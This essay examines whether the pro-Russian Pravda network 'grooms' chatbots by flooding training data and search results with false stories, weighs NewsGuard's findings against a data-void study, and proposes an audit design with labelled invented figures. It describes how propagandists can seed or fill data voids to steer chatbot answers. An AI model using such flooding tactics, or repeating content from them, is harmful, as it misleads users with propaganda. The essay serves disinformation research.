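In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the pro-Russian Pravda network 33% of the time. It interpreted this as "LLM grooming", which means publishing false stories so that they get into chatbots' training data or search results. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, also warns of this tactic. In a passage that appears in Mind Matters' *AI researchers*, the project's researchers and Gary Marcus argue that chatbots' weak reasoning makes the problem worse.

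There is some evidence that propagandists intend to influence language models. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", according to The Daily Declaration (2025). NewsGuard reports that the Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and spread 207 false claims. If every article carried one of these claims, each claim would appear in about 17,000 articles on average. But the real number is probably far lower, because the sites mostly republish and translate whatever pro-Kremlin sources produce. Common Crawl has also archived only a small part of the sites' content.

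In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue instead that chatbots cite these sites when a question falls into a data void, where little else is available. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 prompts about Pravda stories to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They used four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, and collected 416 responses.

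Only 21 responses (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the Pravda link to support a falsehood. Of the other 30, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to a disinformation campaign, while a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". Alyukov and colleagues worry that this last group gives a propaganda site undeserved credibility.

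All 34 citations came from ten narrow prompts, five adapted from NewsGuard's and five written to match details that appeared only in Pravda stories. Three prompts about widely debunked claims produced no citations. At the other prompts' rate, their 96 responses would have included about ten.

This pattern fits the data-void explanation, but it rests on only three prompts, and asking each one 32 times doesn't make them more representative. Almost all of the 34 citations came from Copilot (if all did, that is about a third of its 104 responses), so the study mostly shows how one product's search worked in one week. Alyukov and colleagues call the study preliminary and say they can't rule out other causes.

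The citations also explain few of the false answers, since 17 of the 21 responses that supported a falsehood cited no Pravda link for it. Gemini gave 14 of the 21. The models could have found these claims on other sites, learned them in training or accepted the question's premise. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the models made things up independently, because several chatbots supported the same claims. But chatbots that all tend to accept a question's premise would also agree on false answers.

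They also expected successful grooming to produce Pravda citations across all types of prompts. This test seems too strict. A story that a model learned in training usually comes without a link, so counting links can't detect that kind of grooming. Flooding would also work best on obscure subjects, where there are few other pages.

NewsGuard and its critics also disagree about method. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. In response to critics in general, NewsGuard says that it gives researchers prompts on request and tests claims in the month they are spreading. By the time of a later replication, more fact-checks are online and chatbots give better answers.

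Full Fact's results before and after publication show that this can happen. But NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported a 24% fail rate on Pravda claims in May 2025, a month after the test by Alyukov and colleagues. Time alone therefore probably doesn't explain the gap between 33% and 5%, and differences in prompts and scoring must account for a good part of it.

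The two explanations are compatible. Thirty false pages about a strike would crowd out three accurate pages in search results, but they wouldn't crowd out 300. False stories do the most harm when many are published and there is little good reporting on the subject. A working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, is consistent with this. According to NPR, it found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were common and reliable ones were scarce.

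Lawfare similarly attributes some failures to stories that happen to appear in search results and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the models. A propagandist can also create a data void by inventing an event that no newspaper has any reason to cover. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people may create data voids artificially, but think the Pravda network would concentrate on niche topics if that were its plan. The network might not need to concentrate on them, since republishing everything would fill many voids by accident.

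How much the flooding achieves remains in dispute. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so Dougan's boast is poor evidence of success. For content farms, intent hardly matters, because an owner who publishes thirty versions of an invented strike to sell advertising fills the gap just as well as one who wants to change a chatbot's answer.

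### Separating training from search

An audit of a finished chatbot records its answer and links, but these don't show where a false claim came from. The model may have learned the claim in training and then found a page that repeated it. It may have read the claim on a page that it didn't cite. Or it may have had no information and accepted the premise of the question. The companies' explanations don't identify the source either. After the newspaper Les Echos found Le Chat repeating falsehoods about France and the Macrons in 58% of English answers and 31% of French ones, Mistral linked the problem to differences between assistants with and without web search, according to Euronews (2025).

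The age of the tested material helps show where the chatbots' errors came from. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they spread, and the stories in the NPR test were at most about seven months old. Few of the chatbots can have learned much about them in training, so most of the failures must have come from search or from the question itself. Demos used an organisation founded in 2021, whose articles could have been in both the training data and the search results. Miller thinks the problem in the Demos case is retrieval, which lets propagandists influence answers "without touching the model at all", but the published percentages aren't enough to confirm this.

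A better audit would ask the same version of a model the same neutral questions about false stories, with search on and off. Half of the stories would concern events well before the model's knowledge cutoff, and half would concern events after it. The researchers would also invent control stories that are as plausible as the real rumours, and never publish them. The model can't have learned or looked up these control stories, so the rate at which it accepts them would measure how often it guesses or goes along with the question.

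Let *F* be the share of answers that assert a circulating false story and *C* the share that assert a control story. For events before the cutoff, the effect of training is

$$T = F_{\text{off}} - C_{\text{off}}$$

and for any event the effect of search is

$$R = (F_{\text{on}} - C_{\text{on}}) - (F_{\text{off}} - C_{\text{off}})$$

These invented results show how the calculation works:

| Share of answers asserting the story | Search off | Search on |
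|---|---|---|
| Circulating story, event before cutoff | 22% | 24% |
| Control story, event before cutoff | 10% | 6% |
| Circulating story, event after cutoff | 11% | 28% |
| Control story, event after cutoff | 10% | 6% |

Training accounts for 12 points before the cutoff (22 − 10). Search adds 6 points to the older stories and 21 to the newer ones, for which fewer corrections exist. With search off, the difference should be close to zero after the cutoff, as it is here. A large difference would mean that the control stories were less believable than the real rumours or that the stated cutoff was wrong.

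The number of stories matters more than the number of chatbots. If rates vary between stories by the 20 points assumed earlier, researchers would need about 44 circulating stories and 44 controls to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point effect. They would also need to draw the stories from the content farms, because fact-checkers' lists leave out the obscure, undebunked inventions that a model is most likely to accept.

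Researchers usually need a developer's interface to switch search off reliably, and companies would object, as they did to Full Fact, that ordinary users see something different. To answer this, researchers could also run the version with search in the public app. They should record every page the model retrieves, not only those it cites, and repeat some questions with the false page removed from the results. If the false answer disappears, the page caused it. If it remains, researchers using an open model such as Olmo could search its training corpus for the story and test whether *T* is larger for stories that appear on more pages.
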